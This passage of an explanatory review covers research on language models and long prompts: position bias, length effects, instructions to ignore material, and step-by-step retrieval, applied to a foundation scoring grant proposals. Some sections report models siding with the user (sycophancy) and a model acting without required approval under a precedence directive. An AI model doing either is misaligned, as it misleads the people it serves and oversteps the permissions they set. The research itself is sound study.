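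In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of analysis to trained models by estimating how much each layer relies on its residual connection. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory that ignored residual connections. They also found that position codes can strengthen the bias towards the end of the prompt. This is compatible with Chowdhury's result, which concerns models with untrained attention.

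Both papers measure influence on a vector, not accuracy. Chowdhury says the bias is not necessarily insurmountable. Architecture alone can't explain why Qwen3-235B has a much smaller gap than Qwen3-1.7B on English documents, since both are causal transformers with residual connections.

The other explanation is that models learn the bias because their training rewards it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. They used two tasks from research on human memory. In one, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the other, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words.

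Models that learned the whole-list task recalled nearly everything and tended to start from the beginning of the list. Models that learned the other task favoured the end. When two GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy was U-shaped, higher at both ends of the list than in the middle. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, still recalled almost every word but began its answers from either end.

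The most likely explanation is that the architecture gives the model an initial bias, which training can then strengthen or reduce. This is hard to explain by architecture alone, because the same architecture produced different biases after different training. Training doesn't explain everything either, because the models still favoured the beginning in the whole-list task, which gave no position special importance. A recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, did the same, but T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, did not.

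*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) also supports the idea that training can reduce this weakness in the middle of the prompt. It followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. At first, the model was much less certain of the right answer when the relevant passage lay 30% to 80% of the way through a prompt of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This gap shrank considerably as training went on.

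*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the best possible reader ignores order if the answer's position carries no information, but learns to discount some positions if it does. The paper also presents a training method that reduces this position bias in six models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A user who can't retrain a model has to measure its bias, because the bias depends on training data that developers rarely describe.

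### Length without distraction

A long prompt might make a model do worse even when it finds the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate this effect from failures to find the passage. They put the evidence for each short task at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were grade-school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), short programming problems (HumanEval), and adding up three variables from a list of 50.

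In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and a single wrong token counted as a failure. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2%. Because recitation was tested separately, the result shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but not that it did so every time it tried to solve a problem.

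The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller, but with 30,000 spaces Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task and Mistral-7B lost 30 on GSM8K. They then moved the spaces to the front of the prompt so that the evidence came directly before the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

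The final experiment used the original layout but blocked all attention to the filler. The model could read only the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but the two were still 30,000 positions apart. Llama fell from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. Mistral lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

Du and colleagues' experiments don't quite establish their conclusion that length alone does harm. When they blocked attention to the filler, the evidence was still far from the question, and when they moved the evidence next to the question, the model could still attend to the blank spaces. Llama and Mistral encode position only by the distance between tokens, so if the spaces came first and the model could not attend to them, its computation and result would be the same as with the short prompt. The harm must therefore come from the distance between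 evidence and question, the filler, or both. This distinction rarely matters in practice, since a long prompt almost always includes at least one of them.

Larger models from the same period were more robust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task at any length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but only 6.0 on GSM8K, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers, though the paper doesn't investigate this. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

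### Long prompts in 2026

Models have since become much better at finding a fact in a long prompt. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored close to the maximum on simple recall, even at the longest length.

The models did much worse on three tasks that required combining information from the whole prompt: a long version of the cup game, counting coins in changing piles, and keeping track of buy and sell orders in a market. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing.

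This is partly a limit on serial computation, because a longer prompt contains more swaps. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code and gave reasoning models only about 16,000 extra tokens, which many used up without making much progress. The models' trouble with learning patterns is clearer evidence that length itself hurts performance. These tasks included predicting a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. More games should make the prediction easier, but performance on these tasks generally fell in long prompts.

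In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models' scores on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with their scores on prompts of up to a million. Extending the range lowered the overall score by an average of 24.3%, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

The loss in score with longer prompts also varied between tasks within the same model. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving one of several similar items fell from 88.21 to 47.31, while its score for learning a task from examples was still 97.96 at the longer range. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern. Some of these losses may have occurred because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of any prompt that exceeded a model's limit, which could have removed the passage the model was supposed to retrieve.

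At more common lengths, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models, though one model showed no loss. Many models also invented more answers about people or things that the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of such answers rose from 41.67% to 53.89%.

Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as prompt length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions.

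A current model should therefore have little trouble finding a stated fact in the foundation's 6,000-token prompt. But a correct answer to a simple look-up question is weak evidence of how well the model can check that every budget change is consistent with the earlier ones in an application with 300 pages of attachments.

### Moving the evidence into a new prompt

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked the model to recite the relevant evidence from the long prompt, then put the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt without the filler. Mistral-7B gave these results on GSM8K, with essays as filler:

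| Filler tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the long prompt | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Recite, then answer in a new prompt | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

At 26,250 tokens, the method raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit probably comes from the recitation step itself, but most of it appears only in the longer prompts.

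GPT-4o gained less because it had lost less accuracy. Du and colleagues tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard set of long-context tests. On the harder task, the method raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, the method made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

The new prompt is important to the method. If the model recites the evidence and answers in the same conversation, the evidence is close to the answer, but the long text remains. In the experiment with spaces at the front of the prompt, performance still fell when the evidence was right next to the question.

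The remedy works only if the model recites the right material, because the second prompt contains only what the model recited. Du and colleagues left the smaller open-weight models out of the RULER test because those models' retrieval errors made the results worse than answering directly. Evidence that is spread over many pages, or that matters only in combination, is also harder to extract than a maths problem in one block.

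For a long application, the foundation could ask the model for exact quotations about the methods, the team's plan and the budget, and then have it score those quotations in a new prompt. A text search can confirm that each quotation appears in the proposal, though it can't show whether the model left out something important. Both prompts should omit the reputation paragraph. If the first prompt included it, the prizes could influence which passages the model quoted, even if the second prompt didn't mention them.

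## Telling the model what to attend to or ignore

Under the foundation's instruction to score a proposal "on its text alone", the model must use one passage and disregard another. In most tests of such instructions, the model had to answer without writing out steps first, so these tests measure the effect of the instruction by itself.

### Pointing to a passage

Telling models to look at the middle of a prompt might reduce their tendency to miss material there. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024), in *Attention Instruction*, tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They reused the questions from the original lost-in-the-middle experiment, with three or nine documents per prompt, only one of which contained the answer. They added two sentences before the documents. The first stated where the answer was, and the second told the model to use that part as its main reference.

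Accuracy hardly changed when these sentences described a place, such as the "midsection" of the search results. But naming the right document by its number raised Llama-2-chat's accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and naming a wrong one lowered it by up to 25. The other models showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller changes.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the document numbers with the labels "beginning", "midsection" and "tail". These words worked almost as well as numbers, although they had failed as descriptions of position. This fits how attention works, because the model can match a label in the instruction to the same label in front of a document, while nothing in the text itself marks the middle of a list.

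They also measured attention from the last token of the prompt in one of the Mistral models, averaged over ten examples. The document named in the instruction received more attention whether or not it contained the answer. But the added sentences also stated where the answer was, so some of the 25-point loss may come from the model relying on a false statement. In practice, users can name the right document only if they already know where the answer is.

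These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well handle position words better. The foundation can avoid the problem by putting the heading "Proposal" above the proposal and using that word in the instruction instead of "the first part".

### Saying which source takes priority

An instruction can also tell a model which of two conflicting sources to follow. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested this with saved notes about a user and procedures written by a developer. In one scenario, the notes showed that the user deployed software to an old server, but the procedure required a new one. The request was only to start the deployment, so the model's action showed which source it had followed.

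Pandey wrote 52 such scenarios and ran each three times per condition. In one condition, a directive at the top of the prompt gave the procedures "absolute and total precedence". The table shows how often each model followed the procedure, first without the directive and then with it. Its four columns cover conflicts about facts, output format, the steps of a task, and whether the model may take an action.

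| Model | Facts | Format | Steps | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |

The directive clearly worked on the two stronger models, though only GPT-OSS reached 100%, and only in two columns. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse on facts and steps. Each figure comes from at most 39 runs, so those two declines could be chance, but the directive didn't make the model comply in either case.

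The largest change was also a side effect. In the permission scenarios, the procedure required an action that the notes forbade, such as migrating a database without approval. GPT-OSS usually held back without the directive but acted in 90% of runs with it, even though the directive didn't mention permissions. Similarly, if the foundation's prompt gives the proposal precedence over everything else, the model may also discount a note that the applicant misused an earlier grant.

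Telling a model which source to rely on doesn't necessarily stop the order of the sources from mattering. *Same evidence, different judgments* also tested three vision models on images paired with a false description. The standard prompt told the models to answer from the image, but they chose the answer the image supported 12 to 28 percentage points more often when the image came after the description. For example, on one set of images, Idefics3 chose that answer 95.0% of the time with the image last and 66.9% with the image first.

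With an explicit rule to prioritise the image in a conflict, this order effect was between 89% and 145% of its original size. In a similar test with speech recordings, the effect was 22.5 points with a neutral prompt, 27.5 with the standard one and 34.6 with stronger wording in favour of the recording. These figures measure only the difference between the two orders, so the rule may have made the models rely more on the image in both orders without reducing that difference. A foundation that tells its model to trust the proposal over the reputation paragraph should still check whether swapping the two changes the scores.

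### Asking the model to ignore what it has read

An investigator can check whether a model has ignored a fact by sending the same prompt without the fact and comparing the answers. This check is impossible with a person, because there is no copy of that person who never learned the fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to test whether instructions can make a model answer as if it didn't know someone's race or gender.

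The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and "yes" always favoured the person. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, which made 520 prompts. A ninth version of each decision left out race and gender and used "they". The answer to that version is called the blind answer.

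They tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. For the first word of each answer, they computed

r = ln(P(yes) / P(no)).

This scale is in logits. At 0, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and its blind answer to the same decision.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
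| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted rewrite in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. With no instruction, Qwen's answers differed from the blind ones by an average of 1.34 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. When Qwen was told to ignore race and gender, the average difference was 2.49 logits, enough to raise the same 50% chance to 92%.

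The last row tests something close to a staged prompt. Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender and inserted a correct rewrite as its reply. They then told it to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the rewrite. The model had a clean text directly before the final question, but the original was still in the conversation. Qwen's answers were nearly three times as far from the blind answers as they were with no instruction, and GPT-4.1's were nearly twice as far.

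### Less group bias, worse individual answers

Christian and Mazor also measured average bias towards each group, and by that measure the instructions partly helped. They predicted each answer from the blind answer, then checked whether adding race and gender improved the prediction. If it did, the model systematically favoured some groups.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the blind answer to a loan application is 1 logit, or a 73% chance of "yes". With gender in the prompt, the model gives 2 for men and 0 for women. The gap between the groups is 2, and each answer is 1 away from the blind one. After an instruction to ignore gender, the model gives 5 for everyone. The gap is now 0, but each answer is 4 away from the blind one, and the chance of "yes" is above 99%.

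In the experiment, both models gave more favourable answers when told to ignore race and gender than their blind versions did. The redacted rewrite removed all statistically significant group differences, even though the answers were far from the blind ones. The three simpler instructions only partly reduced group bias. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when it was told to ignore gender or imagine not knowing it.

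Bias could also reverse when the prompt changed but the decision stayed the same. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked to say what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

Some of the added distance may have little to do with race or gender, because an instruction's wording could push the model towards "yes" whoever the applicant is. Adding the same instruction to the blind version would help separate the two effects. Moving from 99.9% to 99.9999% "yes" is also almost 7 logits, so a large distance doesn't always mean a different decision. The results are strong evidence that these models couldn't reproduce their own blind answers on request, but they don't show that GPT-4.1 made a different decision in most cases.

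The right measure depends on how the foundation uses the scores. An instruction that raises every score by one point does no harm if the foundation funds the ten best proposals, but it changes who gets money if the foundation funds every proposal that scores at least 7. A shift that varies between applicants is a problem in both cases, and the average bias towards famous institutions could look small even when this happens.

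### Asking a copy that never saw the facts

If a fresh copy of the model receives only the redacted scenario, its answer can't depend on the removed details. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool that let them send any prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and get its reply. Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

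The models often redacted poorly. Under the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them, and Qwen left them in 78%. Christian and Mazor therefore also gave the models the copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and the significant group biases disappeared.

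A second experiment tested whether models side with the user. It used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. With no further instruction, labelling an account "my side" moved the verdict towards it by 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. No instruction brought Qwen's shift below 11. In GPT-4.1, telling the model to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the shift to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the shift, to 5.9 logits against the user.

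A blind verdict from a fresh copy helped here too, but less. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", but the data can be explained without that. The user's side was still in the conversation when the model received the verdict, so it could have influenced whether the model accepted the verdict.

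The foundation should therefore keep the fresh copy's score as the text-only score and not let a model that has read about the prizes revise it, which makes the process a prompt chain.

### Earlier scores

Grant files often include the score from a previous round, which reviewers should also disregard. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a random prior score, always below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

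Kapetanovic and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, using one of the texts:

| Prompt | Without earlier score | With earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning raised the scores by just as much when there was no earlier evaluation to disregard, so it did not reduce the evaluation's effect. Someone who looked only at the third column would wrongly conclude that the warning had undone about half of the damage. The foundation could make this mistake if it added "ignore the applicant's reputation" to its prompt and saw the scores of unknown applicants rise. It would also have to check whether the instruction raises scores when the prompt contains no reputation paragraph.

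Without the warning, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. The warning removed this effect, but the presence of the revision details still affected the new score. Perhaps the model treated the text as a draft that had already failed once, regardless of the earlier score.

The warning worked much better on a different task. GPT-4.1 had to sort 219 marketing messages into three categories, and some prompts included a wrong label presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. Without the warning, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label, though the margin of error on the difference was about 5 points either way. The model still switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly without it, compared with 17 of 167 when there was no warning.

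These results don't support a general rule about whether warnings work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites similarly mixed evidence. Code auditors given false assurances by another tool found fewer flaws, and instructions did not reliably restore their performance. But models given a wrong reference answer while grading often ignored it.

### Outdated facts

An application may also contain an old budget and a revised one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested a simple version of this problem on models ranging in size from 0.6 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3. The prompt listed values for 46 categories and updated each one between 3 and 400 times, and the model had to give the latest value for each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and most wrong answers were older values from the same category.

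Telling the models to forget the earlier values or focus on the latest ones helped only slightly, even when notes in the text marked most of the earlier material as outdated. Two versions of a budget are much easier to handle than 400 updates, and current models would probably choose the right one most of the time. But the foundation can delete the old budget before it sends the application, which works better than asking the model to ignore it.

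### Leaving something out of the answer

A model may leave a forbidden subject out of its answer and still draw on it. It may also fail to leave it out. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the second problem with 2,500 prompts that strongly or weakly suggested a single word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The instruction told Qwen2.5-7B not to use that word. If P₀ is the probability of the word without this ban, the chance that the model used it anyway was approximately

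P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀)).

The estimated failure rate of a ban on a word is 5% when the model would almost never have chosen the word and 45% when it would certainly have chosen it. The ban usually made the word less likely, but naming the word made it more likely in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and 13% of those where it worked. Everything else in the prompt that favours the word can outweigh the ban.

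Newer models are better at avoiding a word when told to, but the word can still influence what they write. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret word and told them not to mention it or hint at it in a story. The word never appeared, but a model that read two stories could tell which one went with a given word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When told to avoid all associations with the word, most of the models avoided it so strongly that the reader model picked the wrong story more often than chance, which shows that the word still affected the text.

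Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. When a model was told not to mention white bears, a probe detected the concept far more easily than when the prompt didn't refer to it, though less easily than when the prompt asked for it. Some of this is unsurprising, since the words "white bear" were in the prompt, but the concept was also easier to detect when the prompt only described the animal. Llama-3.1-8B avoided the word completely, and its answers were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than its answers to prompts that didn't refer to it. The study doesn't establish that the activations caused even this small shift.

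Instructions in a staged prompt can still give material more weight by naming the proposal by its heading, listing the criteria and stating which source to follow if sources conflict. But in these tests, telling a model to ignore something did not reliably produce the answer it would have given without that material. The foundation can keep the single prompt if it measures how much the reputation paragraph changes the first score and finds that change acceptable. Otherwise it has to leave that paragraph out of the first call.

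## Having the model write out each step

A model that writes before it answers can go back to the prompt many times. It computes a new query for every token, and the query depends on what it has just written. Once the foundation's model has written the heading "Methods", its next queries can give more weight to the proposal's pages on methods. When it writes "Budget" two sentences later, its queries can give more weight to the budget table. Later queries can also easily use the sentences about methods, which are now only a few tokens back in the text.

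Writing out steps can therefore make a model use information in order, even though it can read all the material at every step. To check whether this happens, researchers record which parts of the prompt the model attends to at each step and then interfere with that attention.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

Attention in each layer is split among several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from the prompt. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, asked the models about it, and counted how often each head attended most to the token in that sentence that the model wrote next. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the hidden sentence. Switching off these retrieval heads made the models invent answers,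 while switching off random heads did much less damage.

Switching off the retrieval heads in Mistral-7B made its answers worse when it wrote out a chain of thought, but hardly affected the answers it gave immediately. This suggests that written reasoning depends on the model retrieving information from the prompt. However, a model of this size may have had little accuracy to lose on maths problems when it answered without written steps.

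The active heads change as the model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads were copying at an average step, but 238 copied at least once. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only about 28% were active at both. Switching off the heads active at each step did far more harm than switching off a similar number of the usual retrieval heads. This is partly true by definition, because the heads they switched off were those already attending to the token the model was about to write. But they found a similar pattern on questions that require combining facts from several passages, where they used a broader definition of retrieval.

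### Counting with and without a list

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, used a task that let them follow the order of retrieval step by step. They scattered up to 20 short records through essays by Paul Graham and asked models to count the records. One record, for example, gave Seoul a score of 86 in a city audit. The passages had 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. They made 12 comparisons between reasoning and answering directly, most within a single model, using models of roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters.

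Reasoning raised average accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 28 to 63 points. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Long passages remained a problem even with reasoning. With five records, Gemma-4-E4B got every count right at 1,000 tokens but only 43.3% at 20,000.

Shan and colleagues then examined attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the model had to give the count immediately, certain heads spread their attention over all the records at once, which the paper calls broad retrieval. To measure the spread, let pⱼ be the share of a head's attention to the records that goes to record j. The effective number of records is then

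exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

If attention is divided equally among ten records, the effective number of records is 10. If one record gets half the attention and the other nine split the rest equally, it is 6. In the heads with the strongest broad retrieval, the effective number averaged about 80% of the number of records present.

When the model reasoned, it listed the records one by one, and certain attention heads shifted to the next record just before the model listed it. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval. In one passage with ten records, 92% of a Qwen head's attention to the records was on the third record just before the model wrote it. The figures for the fourth and fifth records were 89% and 90%.

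The model's internal count also became clearer. Shan and colleagues averaged Qwen's vectors for each count from 1 to 10, then matched new vectors to the nearest average. This method identified the count correctly 98% of the time from vectors at the end of a listed item. In the runs without reasoning, it was correct 46% of the time from vectors at the end of each record in the prompt, compared with 10% for guessing. The 98% comes only from correct, numbered lists, so the written numbers may have helped considerably. In a separate set of lists without numbers, the method was correct 70% of the time for Qwen and 48% for Gemma.

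### Interfering with the list

Attention patterns alone don't show that the model relies on them. So partway through a list, Shan and colleagues switched off the heads with the strongest targeted retrieval. The model's rate of failing to write the correct next item rose by 60 points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points when they switched off random heads in the same layers.

The researchers also used activation patching on unnumbered lists. Suppose the model has just listed the fifth record, and the researchers replace its vectors for that item with those from a point where it had just listed the sixth. If the vectors encode the model's place in the list, it should skip the sixth record and write the seventh. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. In control trials, where the researchers put back the item's own vectors, Qwen never skipped ahead and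 Gemma did so twice. After a successful skip, the models almost always continued correctly from the new place.

The vectors contain the record's content as well as its place in the list. The model might therefore find the next record by searching the passage for whatever follows "Seoul", without counting. Either method would produce the order specified in a staged prompt.

Finally, the researchers kept the finished list but set the vectors for the original records to zero. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they blanked the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. By the time these models gave the total, they were relying almost entirely on the list they had written. Separate tests are needed to show whether models also rely on their written steps in less mechanical tasks.

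### Lists that the user asks for

In the experiments above, the models produced their lists while reasoning. Shan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a staged prompt. They turned reasoning off and told Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to list each record once, in passage order, as an unnumbered bullet with the city and score, and then report the total. With no hidden reasoning, the list was the first thing the models wrote.

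Qwen wrote every record exactly once, in the right order and format, and gave the correct total on 297 of 300 passages. Gemma did so on 229. When they had to give the count immediately, both models were wrong on each of ten test passages with ten records.

The interventions had similar effects on both kinds of list:

| Test | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, instructed list | Gemma, reasoning | Gemma, instructed list |
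|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra failures on the next item with targeted heads off | 60 points | 50 points | 80 points | 100 points |
| Skipped ahead after patching | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Correct total, no intervention | 97% | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| Correct total, original records blanked | 97% | 91% | 70% | 62% |
| Correct total, written list blanked | 1% | 12% | 15% | 30% |

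The first row comes from only ten trials per model and condition, so the differences it shows between the two kinds of list mean little. But the table as a whole is good evidence that an ordinary instruction to work through material in order can make a model retrieve it in that order.

In the fourth row, blanking the original records after the models had written a list as instructed lowered Qwen's score by 9 points and Gemma's by 17, so both models still drew on the prompt for the total. Similarly, the final recommendation to the foundation can still depend on the raw material after the model has written out a first step.

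The experiment also included nothing like the reputation paragraph, which looks relevant but has to stay out of step one. The models only had to skip essays unrelated to the count. Shan and colleagues showed that the intended record influenced the intended line, but they did not test whether the seventh record also influenced the third line. The prizes could raise the methods score even while the model retrieves the right sentences.

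The foundation can still make its first step more like the instructed list. For each criterion, the model could copy the relevant sentence from the proposal, then comment on it, then give a score. An instruction to "consider the text carefully" doesn't specify what to retrieve, so nobody can check whether the model left something out.

Training on written lists may be enough to produce targeted retrieval. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to count characters in shuffled Shakespeare. The model that learned to list the characters before giving the count reached 95% accuracy and developed targeted attention heads, while the one that learned to give only the count reached 21% and developed broad ones. Shan and colleagues trained each model only once.

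### How errors add up

A list has to succeed at every step. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, and any failure spoils the result, then

P(correct) = (1 − γ)^N.

If each step fails 2% of the time, three steps all succeed about 94% of the time, ten steps about 82% and twenty about 67%. The approximation 1 − Nγ, where N is the number of steps and γ is the failure rate per step, gives 80% for ten steps and 60% for twenty, so it is accurate only when the total risk is small. To get all twenty steps right 95% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 390 attempts.

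A list can still do better than a direct answer. Shan and colleagues treat a direct count as a noisy estimate whose typical error grows in proportion to the number of records. The answer is correct if the estimate falls within half a record of the truth:

P(correct) = 2Φ(1 / (2Nσ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate with one record. If σ is 0.1, the chance of a correct count is 90% with three records, 38% with ten and 20% with twenty. The list does better in all three cases at 2% failure per step.

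The formula for lists predicted median accuracy at new counts to within about 3.6 points, and the formula for direct answers to within about 15. But γ is estimated from final answers, so it reflects more than failed retrieval. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 runs without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it used up its 4,096 output tokens, mostly by repeating phrases. Predictions based on shorter passages were also badly wrong for passages of 25,000 tokens or more, by 44 points for Qwen3-32B.

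Errors in a staged prompt may not be independent either. If the model misreads the total budget in step one, every later step can use the wrong figure. But a score from 1 to 10 can still be right when the model misses a detail that would make an exact count wrong. The formula is most useful to the foundation as a warning against adding unnecessary steps.

### Looking something up after reasoning

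The counting models copied from the prompt at every step, but a model that reasons for a while before it looks something up may do much worse. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long table of numeric keys and random values. In one version, the prompt stated which key to look up. In the other, the model first had to solve a maths problem whose answer was the key. The results table gives average accuracy for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

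| Model | Key stated | Key from a maths problem | Correct key inserted after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

Maths errors explain little of the drop, because the models usually solved the problems. For the last column, Whitecross and Rahimi used only correctly solved problems and stopped the model where it began to look up the value. They inserted the correct key and the exact beginning of the entry, so the model only had to copy the rest. Most of the models still failed more than half the time. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly found the key 2880, wrote out more than 250 keys as if scanning the table, and then invented a value.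 It invented the same value after the researchers inserted the key.

Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning text distracts the model because it resembles what the model has to find. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) offers some indirect support by attributing most of the retrieval loss in longer prompts to competing passages. The amount of reasoning text can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill's accuracy fell by almost half when it had to solve a problem first, even though it wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens. All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger current models may do much better.

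To fix this, they trained models to mark exact quotations while reasoning. Inside the marks, the software allows only tokens that continue a string already in the prompt or the earlier output. On the task with maths problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.0% to 97.6% in short prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones. Much of the gain came from the training, since the trained model averaged 72.1% over all lengths without the restriction on copying, compared with 92.8% with it.

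The foundation can't impose such a restriction on an ordinary commercial model, but it can ask the model to begin each step with the quotation. The model then retrieves the information close to the relevant heading, as in the counting lists.

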